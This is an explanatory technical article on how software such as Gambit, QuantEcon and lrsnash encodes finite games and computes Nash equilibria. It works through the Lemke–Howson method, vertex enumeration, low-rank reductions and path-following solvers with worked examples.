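# Software for finite games: how games are encoded and how their equilibria are computed

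## Finite games, equilibria and the size of a payoff table

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Economists use it to analyse auctions and competing firms, and computer scientists use it to analyse networks and automated markets. A finite game has a limited number of players, each with a limited list of choices, so a computer can hold a complete description of it. Programs such as Gambit, an open-source library begun in the 1980s, store that description and search it for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour where no player could gain by changing only their own behaviour.

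The most direct description of a finite game is a table of every player's payoff in every possible outcome. This table is small and convenient for two players, but no computer could store it for twenty players with a dozen or so choices each. Most later encodings were devised to avoid this problem.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, define a finite game as n players, each player i having a finite set of strategies Sᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, and uᵢ assigns each profile a number that measures how much player i values the outcome. Under uncertainty, each player tries to maximize their expected payoff.

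The normal form, also known as the strategic form, writes these functions out as a table with one cell per profile and one number per player in each cell. Here player 1 picks a row while player 2, at the same moment, picks a column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| Row 3 | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell, so row 2 against column 2 gives 5 to player 1 and 6 to player 2. This 3×2 game comes from *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic and Extensive Form* (von Stengel, 2011), a textbook chapter first printed in 2007. QuantEcon's *lemke howson*, the manual page for a solver in a Python economics library, has since reused it as sample input.

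The extensive form uses a tree to represent a game that unfolds over time. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a move, and each endpoint gives the players' payoffs. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart.

Savani and von Stengel (2014), in *Game Theory Explorer*, use a small game from the economist Bagwell to show how an information set can change a game's payoff table and its equilibria. Player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses l or r. The payoffs are 5, 2 for (T, l); 3, 1 for (T, r); 6, 3 for (B, l); and 4, 4 for (B, r). If player 2's two nodes form one information set, player 2 moves without knowing what player 1 did, and the only equilibrium is (B, r). If player 2 can see the first move, player 2 has four strategies instead of two, because each strategy must specify a reply to T and a reply to B. The table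 doubles from four cells to eight, and the game gains an equilibrium in which player 1 commits to T and gets 5 rather than 4.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over Sᵢ, and its support is the set of strategies that it plays with positive probability. A pure strategy is the special case with a support of one. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a profile is the product of the separate probabilities. Daskalakis and Leyton-Brown, in *Equilibrium Computation in Normal Form Games*, accordingly write player i's expected payoff as a weighted sum over the whole table:

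uᵢ(σ) = Σ uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) · σ₁(a₁) · … · σₙ(aₙ), summing over every profile (a₁, …, aₙ).

A best response is a strategy that earns player i the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies, which the notation σ₋ᵢ collects. Regret is the amount by which a player falls short of that:

regretᵢ(σ) = max uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ), taking the maximum over player i's pure strategies aᵢ.

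The maximum need only cover pure strategies, because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, and an average never exceeds its largest term. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's regret is zero, and an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds ε.

Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, proves the best-response condition: a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is one. This gives programs a finite test, whereas the definition of a best response compares a strategy with infinitely many mixtures. To prove the condition, let v be the highest payoff that any pure strategy earns against σ₋ᵢ. Player i's regret is the sum, over all pure strategies, of the probability of playing each strategy times the amount by which its payoff falls short of v. No term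 is negative, so the sum is zero only if every strategy with positive probability earns v.

The 3×2 game has three equilibria:

| Player 1's probabilities (rows 1, 2, 3) | Player 2's probabilities (columns 1, 2) | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 and 3 |
| (4/5, 1/5, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | 3 and 14/5 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) | 4 and 8/3 |

Take the second one. Against (2/3, 1/3), player 1's rows earn:

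- row 1: 3 · 2/3 + 3 · 1/3 = 3
- row 2: 2 · 2/3 + 5 · 1/3 = 3
- row 3: 0 · 2/3 + 6 · 1/3 = 2

Rows 1 and 2 tie for the maximum, and player 1 mixes only those two, so player 1's regret is zero. Against (4/5, 1/5, 0), player 2's columns earn:

- column 1: 3 · 4/5 + 2 · 1/5 = 14/5
- column 2: 2 · 4/5 + 6 · 1/5 = 14/5

Player 2 is indifferent and has no regret either. Hyon (2010) calculates the same payoffs by hand in *Calcul des équilibres de Nash pour un jeu stratégique à 2 joueurs*.

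Equal payoffs within the support are not enough for an equilibrium, because a strategy outside the support may earn more. Suppose player 2 plays each column half the time. Rows 1 and 3 then both earn 3, but row 2 earns 3.5, so a player 1 who mixes rows 1 and 3 has a regret of 1/2.

Each player's equilibrium probabilities come from the *other* player's payoffs. The 4/5 in the example is the probability that makes player 2's two columns equally good. Von Stengel's 2021 text has a similar game in which player 1's payoffs are the same but player 2's are (3, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). Player 2's equilibrium mixtures stay the same, while player 1's two mixed strategies change to (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 3/5, 2/5). Anyone checking a solver's output against a textbook needs to know which of the two games the textbook uses.

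The ε in the definition matters because much software works with rounded decimals. If player 2's mixture is rounded to (0.67, 0.33), row 2 earns 2.99 instead of 3. Player 1, who still plays row 2 a fifth of the time, then has a regret of 0.002. The rounded profile is no longer an exact equilibrium, but it is a 0.002-Nash equilibrium, and the difference is negligible for most purposes.

All of this arithmetic was linear because, with two players, a strategy's expected payoff depends on only one opponent's probabilities. With three or more players, the expected payoff formula multiplies the opponents' probabilities together, so the equilibrium conditions become polynomial equations and inequalities. Von Stengel describes the structure and computation of equilibria in these games as much more complicated. Solvers for two-player games are largely separate from those for games with more players.

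### One equilibrium or all of them

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix, meaning choose among their actions at random. Without mixing there may be none. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever is losing could always win by switching. Although an equilibrium always exists when mixing is allowed, nobody knows a fast general method of finding one.

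Software can try to find a single equilibrium, called a sample equilibrium in the literature, or the complete set. On the 3×2 game, the QuantEcon solver started from row 2 returns only the equilibrium at (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The routine in the teaching notebook *Implementing Support Enumeration in Python* goes through the possible supports one pair at a time and prints all three equilibria. A user who saw only the first solver's answer would not learn that player 2 does better in both of the others. As Savani and von Stengel point out, a sample equilibrium also cannot show whether a game has only one, which an economist who wants to predict behaviour often needs to know.

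The complete set of equilibria can be very large. Suppose two players each have the same n strategies, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. It is an equilibrium for both to mix evenly over the same non-empty group of strategies, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. With 20 strategies each, a table of 800 numbers has 1,048,575 equilibria. Researchers once conjectured that 2ⁿ − 1 was the maximum for any n×n game without special ties between payoffs. Oyama's *Tools for Game Theory in QuantEcon.py* runs von Stengel's 1997 counterexample, a 6×6 game with 75 equilibria where the conjecture allowed 63.

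With ties, the set of equilibria can even be infinite. In the version of Bagwell's game where player 2 sees the first move, player 1 can play B in equilibrium while player 2 answers B with b, which gives each player 4, and threatens to answer T with r. Player 2 never has to carry out the threat, so r can have any probability from 1/2 to 1. Savani and von Stengel's program lists the endpoints of each such range and reports which ones belong together.

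### How the table grows

The size of the normal form follows directly from its definition. Player 1 has |S₁| strategies, each of which can meet any of player 2's |S₂| strategies, and so on, so the number of profiles is the product of the strategy counts. Each profile needs one payoff per player:

representation size = n × |S₁| × |S₂| × … × |Sₙ|.

The 3×2 game needs 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 numbers. When n players each have s strategies, the table needs n · sⁿ numbers.

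| Players | Strategies each | Profiles | Payoffs to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 590,490 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |
| 20 | 13 | about 1.9 × 10²² | about 3.8 × 10²³ |

Adding players enlarges a payoff table faster than adding strategies does. For a fixed number of players, the table grows only as a power of the number of strategies. A game with two players and a thousand strategies each needs only two million payoffs, which any laptop can hold. Each extra player multiplies the number of cells by that player's number of strategies and adds another payoff to every cell.

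At eight bytes a number, the payoff table for the game in the last row would fill about 3 × 10¹⁵ gigabytes, far too much to store. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, in *Action-Graph Games*, nevertheless found an equilibrium of a game with 20 players and 13 actions each, without writing out the table. Their paper gives the table's size as 9.4 × 10¹³⁴ numbers, which equals 20 × 13¹²⁰. This looks like an error in the exponent, since their own formula gives 20 × 13²⁰.

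A large payoff table takes time to process as well as space to store. The expected-payoff formula has one term for every profile. If all players give positive probability to all their strategies, each of player i's payoffs has a positive weight in the sum, so changing any one of them changes the answer. With an arbitrary table, a program therefore has to read all of player i's payoffs to compute the exact expected payoff. To find player i's regret, the program computes a separate sum for each of player i's strategies, and together these sums use each of player i's payoffs once. Checking all n players means reading the whole table.

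Checking whether a pure profile is an equilibrium requires only a small part of the payoff table, because each player compares alternatives against fixed choices by everyone else. In a game with 10 players and 2 strategies each, the check uses 20 of the 10,240 entries. But a solver looking for mixed equilibria typically evaluates expected payoffs repeatedly as it adjusts the probabilities. For 20 players with 13 strategies each, one full evaluation would take about 12 million years at a billion entries a second.

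This also distorts the usual way of judging algorithms, which calls a method efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of its input. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) notes that a program can find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time from the full table, but the table's size grows exponentially with the number of players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call such problems easy "for the wrong reason". They argue that if a problem matters, describing a typical case of it cannot take an astronomical number of bits.

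### Two questions for any other encoding

An encoding can store fewer numbers than the normal form only if the payoffs have some pattern. Jiang and colleagues think that most large games of practical interest do have one, and it is hard to see how anyone could specify 3.8 × 10²³ unrelated payoffs. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* gives a small example with three players and three strategies each, in which a player's payoff depends only on that player's own choice and the previous player's. Nine numbers per player are enough, 27 in all, where the normal form would need 81.

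A short description of a game is not much use unless algorithms can work on it without unpacking it. Jiang and colleagues imagine giving every game of interest a short ID number. No encoding could be smaller, but a solver would have to look up the full game before it could do anything.

The most important operation on a compactly described game is computing expected payoffs. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) takes as its key assumption about such games that a program can do this in time polynomial in the size of the description. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) calls essentially the same requirement the "polynomial expectation property" and notes that most, but not all, known compact classes have it.

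In circuit games, a single payoff can be easy to look up even when an expected payoff is hard to compute. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) represents each player's payoff function as a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that takes a strategy profile as input and outputs the payoff. The circuit can be far smaller than the payoff table, and looking up any one cell takes a single run. Computing an expected payoff this way would require running the circuit on every profile with positive probability, which is 13²⁰ runs when 20 players each mix over 13 strategies.

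## Solvers for two-player games, from Lemke and Howson (1964) to lrsnash

Once a program knows the two supports of an equilibrium in a two-player game, only simple algebra remains. Take the 3×2 game again and number the pure strategies in one sequence, so that player 1's rows are strategies 1, 2 and 3 and player 2's columns are strategies 4 and 5. Their probabilities are x₁, x₂, x₃, y₄ and y₅. Suppose player 1 mixes rows 2 and 3 while player 2 mixes both columns. By the best-response condition the two rows must earn the same, and so must the two columns:

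- 2y₄ + 5y₅ = 6y₅, with y₄ + y₅ = 1
- 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 6x₂ + x₃, with x₂ + x₃ = 1

The only solution is (1/3, 2/3) for player 2 and (0, 1/3, 2/3) for player 1. Solving linear equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so payoffs that are whole numbers or fractions lead to probabilities that are fractions. A program can store these exactly, as ratios of integers. However, some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibria.

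The hard part is finding the right supports. If player 1 mixes rows 1 and 3 instead, the equation for player 2's indifference gives x₁ = 2 and x₃ = −1, which are not probabilities. Von Stengel shows that in a game without special ties between payoffs, the two supports of an equilibrium always have the same size. That still leaves 923 pairs of equal size to try in a 6×6 game and about 155 million in a 15×15 game. The methods below avoid trying them one at a time.

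### Constant-sum games: a linear program

In a constant-sum game the two payoffs add up to the same number in every cell, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A penalty kick is an example, which von Stengel uses in the lecture slides *Equilibrium Computation in Games*. The entries are the striker's chance of scoring, and the goalkeeper's payoff is the chance of a miss or save:

| | Dive left | Wait | Dive right |
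|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot left | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Shoot right | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The striker looks for the mixture with the best guaranteed chance of scoring, whatever the goalkeeper does. Let L and R be the probabilities of shooting left and right, and let v be the guaranteed chance. The problem is then to maximise v subject to

- v ≤ 0.5L + 1.0R
- v ≤ 0.7L + 0.6R
- v ≤ 1.0L + 0.4R
- L + R = 1, with neither negative.

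This is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The solution is to shoot left with probability 2/3, which guarantees v = 2/3. The goalkeeper solves the corresponding program, minimising u, the highest scoring chance that either shot can achieve. The solution is to dive left with probability 1/6, wait with probability 5/6 and never dive right, which gives u = 2/3.

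In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which implies that v and u are always equal. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium, because the striker cannot score more than 2/3 of the time against this goalkeeper, and the goalkeeper cannot hold this striker below 2/3. The two linear programs are also duals, so solving one also solves the other. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and standard solvers routinely handle thousands of variables.

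The slides also note that all equilibria of a constant-sum game give the same payoffs, and that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Neither is true of the 3×2 game. Its three equilibria give player 2 different payoffs. If player 1 plays row 1 from one equilibrium and player 2 plays (1/3, 2/3) from another, player 1 gets 3 but could get 4 by switching to row 2 or row 3.

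Gambit's program for constant-sum games, lp, returns one extreme point of the equilibrium set even when there are more, according to the Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026). For a game tree, it uses the sequence form, a more compact description of strategies.

Linear programming does not carry over to other two-player games, because player 2 generally has no reason to minimise player 1's payoff. A strategy that guards against the worst case may then be a poor reply to what player 2 actually does.

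### Labels and best-response polytopes

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a method for general two-player games in 1964. Von Stengel explains it using labels, which come from Lloyd Shapley's 1974 account. The labels of a mixed strategy of player 1 are the numbers of the rows it leaves unplayed and of the columns that are best responses to it. Likewise, the labels of a mixed strategy of player 2 are the numbers of the columns it leaves unplayed and of the rows that are best responses to it.

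A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when all five labels appear. A missing label means that some pure strategy has positive probability but is not a best response, which violates the best-response condition. For example, player 1's strategy (4/5, 1/5, 0) has label 3 because row 3 is unplayed, and labels 4 and 5 because both columns are best responses to it. Player 2's strategy (2/3, 1/3) has labels 1 and 2, so the pair is an equilibrium.

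The next step turns strategies into points of a geometric body. Let u be the highest payoff that any row earns against player 2's mixture. Each row then earns at most u, which gives three inequalities such as 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ u. Dividing them all by u, and using y₄ and y₅ from now on for the divided values, removes u from the problem:

- 3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1 (label 1)
- 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1 (label 2)
- 6y₅ ≤ 1 (label 3)
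- y₄ ≥ 0 (label 4)
- y₅ ≥ 0 (label 5)

These inequalities enclose a pentagon, Q. A point of Q has a label when the matching inequality holds with equality. The coordinates no longer add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum restores the probabilities, and 1 divided by the sum is player 1's payoff. Dividing by u works only if u is positive. When it is not, a program adds a constant to all of the player's payoffs, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.

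Player 1's strategies form a solid P in three dimensions, with labels 1, 2 and 3 on the faces x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Its other two faces come from player 2's payoffs:

- 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 (label 4)
- 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 (label 5)

P and Q are the game's best-response polytopes. An equilibrium needs five labels in total, and in a game without ties a point of P has at most three and a point of Q at most two. Only corners, or vertices, have that many, so the search comes down to eleven points:

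| Vertex | Coordinates | Labels | As a mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| p₁ | (1/3, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0, 0) |
| p₂ | (0, 1/6, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1, 0) |
| p₃ | (0, 0, 1/3) | 1, 2, 4 | (0, 0, 1) |
| p₄ | (2/7, 1/14, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | (4/5, 1/5, 0) |
| p₅ | (0, 1/8, 1/4) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
| q₀ | (0, 0) | 4, 5 | none |
| q₁ | (1/3, 0) | 1, 5 | (1, 0) |
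| q₂ | (2/9, 1/9) | 1, 2 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| q₃ | (1/12, 1/6) | 2, 3 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| q₄ | (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 | (0, 1) |

The pairs (p₁, q₁), (p₄, q₂) and (p₅, q₃) have all five labels, and they are the game's three equilibria. The pair (p₀, q₀) also has all five labels, but p₀ and q₀ contain only zeros, so they are not strategies. Von Stengel calls this pair the artificial equilibrium, and the Lemke–Howson method starts there.

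### Complementary pivoting on the 3×2 game

A large game has far too many vertices to list, so the method walks from one to the next along the edges of the polytopes. To do this with algebra, a program gives each payoff inequality a slack variable, which measures how far the inequality is from equality:

- r₁ = 1 − 3y₄ − 3y₅
- r₂ = 1 − 2y₄ − 5y₅
- r₃ = 1 − 6y₅
- s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃
- s₅ = 1 − 2x₁ − 6x₂ − x₃

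Each label now has two variables, such as x₁ and r₁ for label 1 or y₄ and s₄ for label 4. The label is present when at least one of its variables is zero. Finding an equilibrium therefore means solving linear equations in non-negative variables, with at least one zero in each pair. This is a linear complementarity problem, and Gambit's lcp is named after it.

The user picks one label that may go missing along the way. With label 2, the run goes as follows:

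1. Increase x₂ from zero. The slack s₅ reaches zero first, at x₂ = 1/6, while s₄ would have lasted until 1/2. The walk is now at (p₂, q₀), where label 5 occurs twice because y₅ is zero as well.
2. Increase y₅, the partner of s₅. The slack r₃ reaches zero first, at y₅ = 1/6. The walk is at (p₂, q₄), and label 3 occurs twice.
3. Increase x₃, the partner of r₃, and keep s₅ at zero, so that x₂ = (1 − x₃)/6. This makes s₄ equal to 2/3 − (8/3)x₃, which reaches zero at x₃ = 1/4. The walk is at (p₅, q₄), and label 4 occurs twice.
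4. Increase y₄, the partner of s₄, and keep y₅ at 1/6. Now r₂ equals 1/6 − 2y₄ and reaches zero at y₄ = 1/12, before r₁ does. The walk is at (p₅, q₃), and label 2 has returned.

All five labels are present, so the walk stops. Rescaling gives the equilibrium (0, 1/3, 2/3) against (1/3, 2/3), which QuantEcon's solver also returned when started from row 2.

Each step is a pivot, the operation that the simplex method uses to solve linear programs. The simplex method picks a variable whose increase improves the objective. Lemke and Howson's method has no objective. After a free choice at the first step, it always increases the partner of the variable that has just reached zero.

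The starting label can change the answer:

| Starting label | Vertex pairs visited | Equilibrium reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (p₀, q₀), (p₁, q₀), (p₁, q₁) | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0) |
| 2 | (p₀, q₀), (p₂, q₀), (p₂, q₄), (p₅, q₄), (p₅, q₃) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3) |
| 3 | (p₀, q₀), (p₃, q₀), (p₃, q₁), (p₁, q₁) | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0) |
| 4 | (p₀, q₀), (p₀, q₁), (p₁, q₁) | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0) |
| 5 | (p₀, q₀), (p₀, q₄), (p₃, q₄), (p₃, q₃), (p₅, q₃) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3) |

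Rounding errors could make a long run follow the wrong edge. Von Stengel describes a way to pivot using only integers, which avoids both rounding and the work of simplifying fractions at every step. Gambit's lcp uses exact fractions by default but can also use floating-point numbers, which the Gambit Project considers much faster and accurate enough for most games.

### Why the path must end

At every stop before the last, one label is missing and exactly one other label occurs twice. The walk can continue only by dropping one copy of the duplicate, in either P or Q, so exactly two edges meet at that stop. The walk arrives along one and leaves along the other. It cannot visit the same pair of vertices again, because that would require a third edge. It also cannot return to the artificial equilibrium, because only one edge there drops the chosen label and the walk has already used it. Since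 the polytopes have finitely many vertices, the walk must reach a pair with no missing label, which is an equilibrium.

This argument also proves that every two-player game without ties has an odd number of equilibria, and therefore at least one, without using the fixed-point theorems that Nash relied on. For any chosen label, each equilibrium is the end of exactly one path, and so is the artificial equilibrium. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and excluding the artificial equilibrium leaves an odd number.

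### Equilibria out of reach and very long paths

No starting label in the table leads to the equilibrium at (p₄, q₂), for a reason that applies to other games too. Von Stengel proves that every equilibrium has a sign, called its index, and that the two ends of a path have opposite signs. The artificial equilibrium has index −1, so a path from it can only end at an equilibrium with index +1. In a game without ties, the equilibria with index +1 outnumber the others by one. In von Stengel's 6×6 game, 37 of the 75 equilibria therefore have index −1 and can't be reached by any single run from the artificial equilibrium.

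A program can get around this by starting again from an equilibrium it has already found. Giving up label 2 at (p₁, q₁) leads to (p₄, q₁) and then to (p₄, q₂), the missing third equilibrium. The Gambit Project describes lcp as chaining paths together in this way until it has found every equilibrium that such chains can reach. In the 3×2 game, they reach all three.

Chaining does not always find every equilibrium. Shapley's 1974 paper includes a 3×3 game by Robert Wilson in which every starting label leads from the artificial equilibrium to the same equilibrium. The game has two other equilibria, but the paths from each lead only to the other. For this game, lcp returns one equilibrium and does not indicate that others exist.

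The paths can also be long. In 2006, Savani and von Stengel published a family of square games for which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of strategies, whichever starting label the user picks. They extended the construction to non-square games, which are also hard for programs that guess supports. Finding an equilibrium, even with two players, is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions always exist.

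Savani and von Stengel designed their games to be hard, and the method is still in ordinary use. *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (Manson and Sanders, 2026) uses it on a game between two miners with quantum computers. Each miner decides how long to run a quantum search before measuring the result. A longer search is more likely to succeed but gives the rival more time to finish first.

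### Finding every equilibrium

A program that needs the complete set of equilibria can list the vertices of P and Q and look for pairs with all the labels, as in the hand-worked table above. Olvi Mangasarian proposed this method in 1964. It takes much less work than trying supports, because the inequalities exclude mixtures that some unplayed strategy would beat.

According to von Stengel, an n×n game has about 4ⁿ candidate pairs of supports but at most about 2.6ⁿ candidate vertices. A 6×6 game has 923 pairs of equal-sized supports but at most 112 vertices in each polytope, and a 15×15 game has at most 341,088 vertices in each. The saving is also large when one player has only two strategies. If the other player has 1,000, Q has at most 1,001 vertices apart from the origin, compared with about half a million possible supports of one or two rows.

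The same count limits the number of equilibria. Without ties, each vertex of P belongs to at most one equilibrium, so a 6×6 game can have no more than 111. The 75-equilibrium game belongs to a family in which the number of equilibria grows roughly as 2.4ⁿ, so any program that lists them all needs exponential time just to print them.

In *Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games*, Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues (2010) presented a faster version called lrsnash. It lists the vertices of only one polytope and works out which labels a matching point in the other must have. At q₂, which has labels 1 and 2, it looks for points of P with labels 3, 4 and 5 and finds p₄. At q₄, it needs a point with labels 1, 2 and 5. Such a point would have x₃ = 1, but x₃ is at most 1/3 in P, so q₄ belongs to no equilibrium. lrsnash lists the vertices by reverse search, which needs no record of those already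 visited.

The lrslib manual page *lrsnash* (2024) lists three builds of the program that differ in how they store numbers. The standard build uses integers of any length. A 128-bit build is about twice as fast and a 64-bit build three to four times as fast, but both stop if a number grows too large. Running time can also depend heavily on which player's matrix comes first in the input, so for large games the page suggests running both orders at the same time.

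Gambit computes the complete set with enummixed. The program first removes strictly dominated strategies, which cannot be part of an equilibrium, and then lists every extreme equilibrium, including any that lcp cannot reach. According to the Gambit Project's reference page *pygambit.nash.enummixed solve*, the Python version has been able to use lrsnash for the computation since release 16.3.

Exponential growth still limits these solvers to small games. Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues cap the input to their online solver, *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, at 15×15 and invite users with larger games to write to them.

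### Ties and infinite sets of equilibria

Von Stengel calls a two-player game degenerate if some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support. The simplest case is a pure strategy with two pure best responses. Such ties are common, especially in payoff tables derived from game trees, where two strategies may differ only at points that play never reaches.

In the Lemke–Howson method, a tie occurs when two variables can reach zero at the same moment. The next step is then no longer unique, and the method could cycle. The usual fix is to imagine adding tiny amounts ε, ε², ε³ and so on to the right-hand sides of the equations. The program doesn't need a value for ε, because it breaks each tie by comparing the coefficients of these terms in order. This makes the path unique again, so the method still ends at an equilibrium.

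The Gambit manual's example of a game with an infinite set of equilibria is a 3×2 game that Reinhard Selten published in 1975:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

If player 1 plays row 1, player 2 gets 1 from either column, so any mixture of the two is a best response. Row 1 remains a best response for player 1 as long as row 3 earns no more than 1, which happens when player 2 plays column 1 with probability at least 1/2. Every such mixture gives an equilibrium, so these equilibria form a line segment.

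The same conclusion follows from the labels. Row 1 on its own has four labels instead of the usual three: 2 and 3 for the unplayed rows, and 4 and 5 because both columns are best responses. Player 2's strategy then needs only label 1, which is one condition instead of two, so it can vary along an edge of Q rather than being fixed at a vertex.

The Gambit Project shows that enummixed prints two equilibria for this game, row 1 against (1, 0) and row 1 against (1/2, 1/2), which are the ends of the segment. A user who sees only this list could easily conclude that the game has only two equilibria. With the option -c, the program also prints which extreme equilibria belong to the same convex set, and here it puts both in one set.

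Von Stengel describes a general way to assemble the full set of equilibria. He draws a graph with the vertices of P on one side and those of Q on the other, and joins two vertices if together they have all the labels. He then finds every group in which each P vertex is joined to each Q vertex and to which no more vertices can be added. Any mixture of a group's P vertices forms an equilibrium with any mixture of its Q vertices, and the equilibria from all the groups make up the full set. Selten's game has one group, with one vertex from P and two from Q. In a game without ties, every group is a single pair.

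### Low-rank games

Some much larger games can be solved if their payoffs follow a simple pattern. A payoff matrix has rank 2 if every row is a combination of the same two rows. If player 1's matrix in a 500×500 game has rank 2, the payoffs from all 500 rows depend on two numbers calculated from player 2's mixture. Two rank-2 matrices of this size can also be stored as 4,000 numbers instead of 500,000.

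Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff (2025), in *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games*, use low rank to shrink the game. Let A and B be the two players' payoff matrices. The method factorises A + tB, where t is any nonzero number, to find the few directions in which payoffs vary. It then rewrites both matrices in terms of those directions. If A and B each have rank 2, there are at most four directions, so the new matrices are no larger than 4×4.

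The drawback is a more complicated set of strategies. Each player chooses from a four-dimensional polytope that may have hundreds of corners, rather than from all mixtures of four pure strategies. Ordinary two-player solvers do not accept such games, and converting them back into ordinary ones would undo the gain. In one test, a 2×2 game with an eight-cornered strategy set for each player had 5 extreme equilibria, which the program found in 0.1 seconds. The equivalent ordinary game was 8×8, had 148 extreme equilibria and took about 20 seconds.

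Solving the reduced game took about 10 seconds on average on a desktop computer for ten random 500×500 games with two rank-2 matrices. The convex sets of equilibria in the reduced game correspond one-to-one to those of the original and give the same payoffs, but the extreme equilibria may not match. An 8×9 example had 16 extreme equilibria before reduction and 12 after, although both versions had the same four convex sets.

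The reduction is valid only under a rank condition: the columns of A and B together must span a space whose dimension equals the rank of A + tB, and so must their rows. Feinstein and colleagues give a 2×2 game that fails:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The columns of the two matrices, (1, 1) for player 1 and (1, 0) for player 2, span two dimensions, but the rows are all multiples of (0, 1) and span only one. A single rank can't equal both, so no value of t works. With t = −1, the reduced game has one payoff per player, and rebuilding the original game from it loses the payoffs 1, 1 in the top right cell.

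Most of the random low-rank games in the experiments met the condition. The low-rank requirement is more restrictive in practice, because if the payoffs are unrelated numbers, A + tB almost always has full rank and the reduced game is as large as the original.

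## Path-following solvers for three or more players, 1967 to 2026

Suppose three firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 1, two firms that enter together earn 0 each, and three that enter together lose 2 each. Staying out always pays 0. If every firm enters with probability p, an entrant meets no rivals with probability (1 − p)² and two rivals with probability p². The firms are willing to mix only if entering and staying out pay the same, which means

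(1 − p)² = 2p².

The solution is p = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, which is irrational even though every payoff in the game is a whole number. The game also has equilibria with rational probabilities, such as one firm entering while the other two stay out, but in some three-player games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

Two-player games don't have this problem because their equilibrium conditions are linear. With a third player the conditions become polynomial, so most solvers for larger games return an ε-Nash equilibrium in decimals. In the entry game, each firm's regret is about 0.007 at p = 0.41 and about 0.0004 at p = 0.414.

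A strategy profile with small regret can be far from every exact equilibrium, as Jiang and colleagues point out. If a player's two strategies always give payoffs of 1 and 0.999, playing the second has a regret of only 0.001, but no equilibrium uses it. Finding a profile guaranteed to be close to an exact equilibrium is a harder problem. It is complete for the class FIXP, and nobody knows whether FIXP lies within NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

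### The Lemke–Howson method as a shrinking bonus

*Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006) gives a common description of path-following solvers. Each solver starts with a problem that is easy to solve, changes it continuously into the problem of interest, and follows the solution as the problem changes. A theorem that Felix Browder published in 1960 guarantees, under very general conditions, that a connected set of solutions links the two problems.

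The Lemke–Howson method fits this description too. Take the 3×2 game from the previous sections and pay player 1 a bonus for choosing row 2:

- While the bonus is above 1, row 2 against column 2 is an equilibrium, because row 2 earns 5 plus the bonus and row 3 earns only 6.
- When the bonus is exactly 1, rows 2 and 3 tie. Player 1 moves probability from row 2 to row 3 until row 3 has probability 2/3, where player 2's columns also tie.
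- As the bonus falls from 1 to 0, player 2's probability of column 2 falls from 1 to 2/3, which keeps rows 2 and 3 equal.

When no bonus is left, the players' strategies are (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3), the same equilibrium that the pivoting method reached from label 2.

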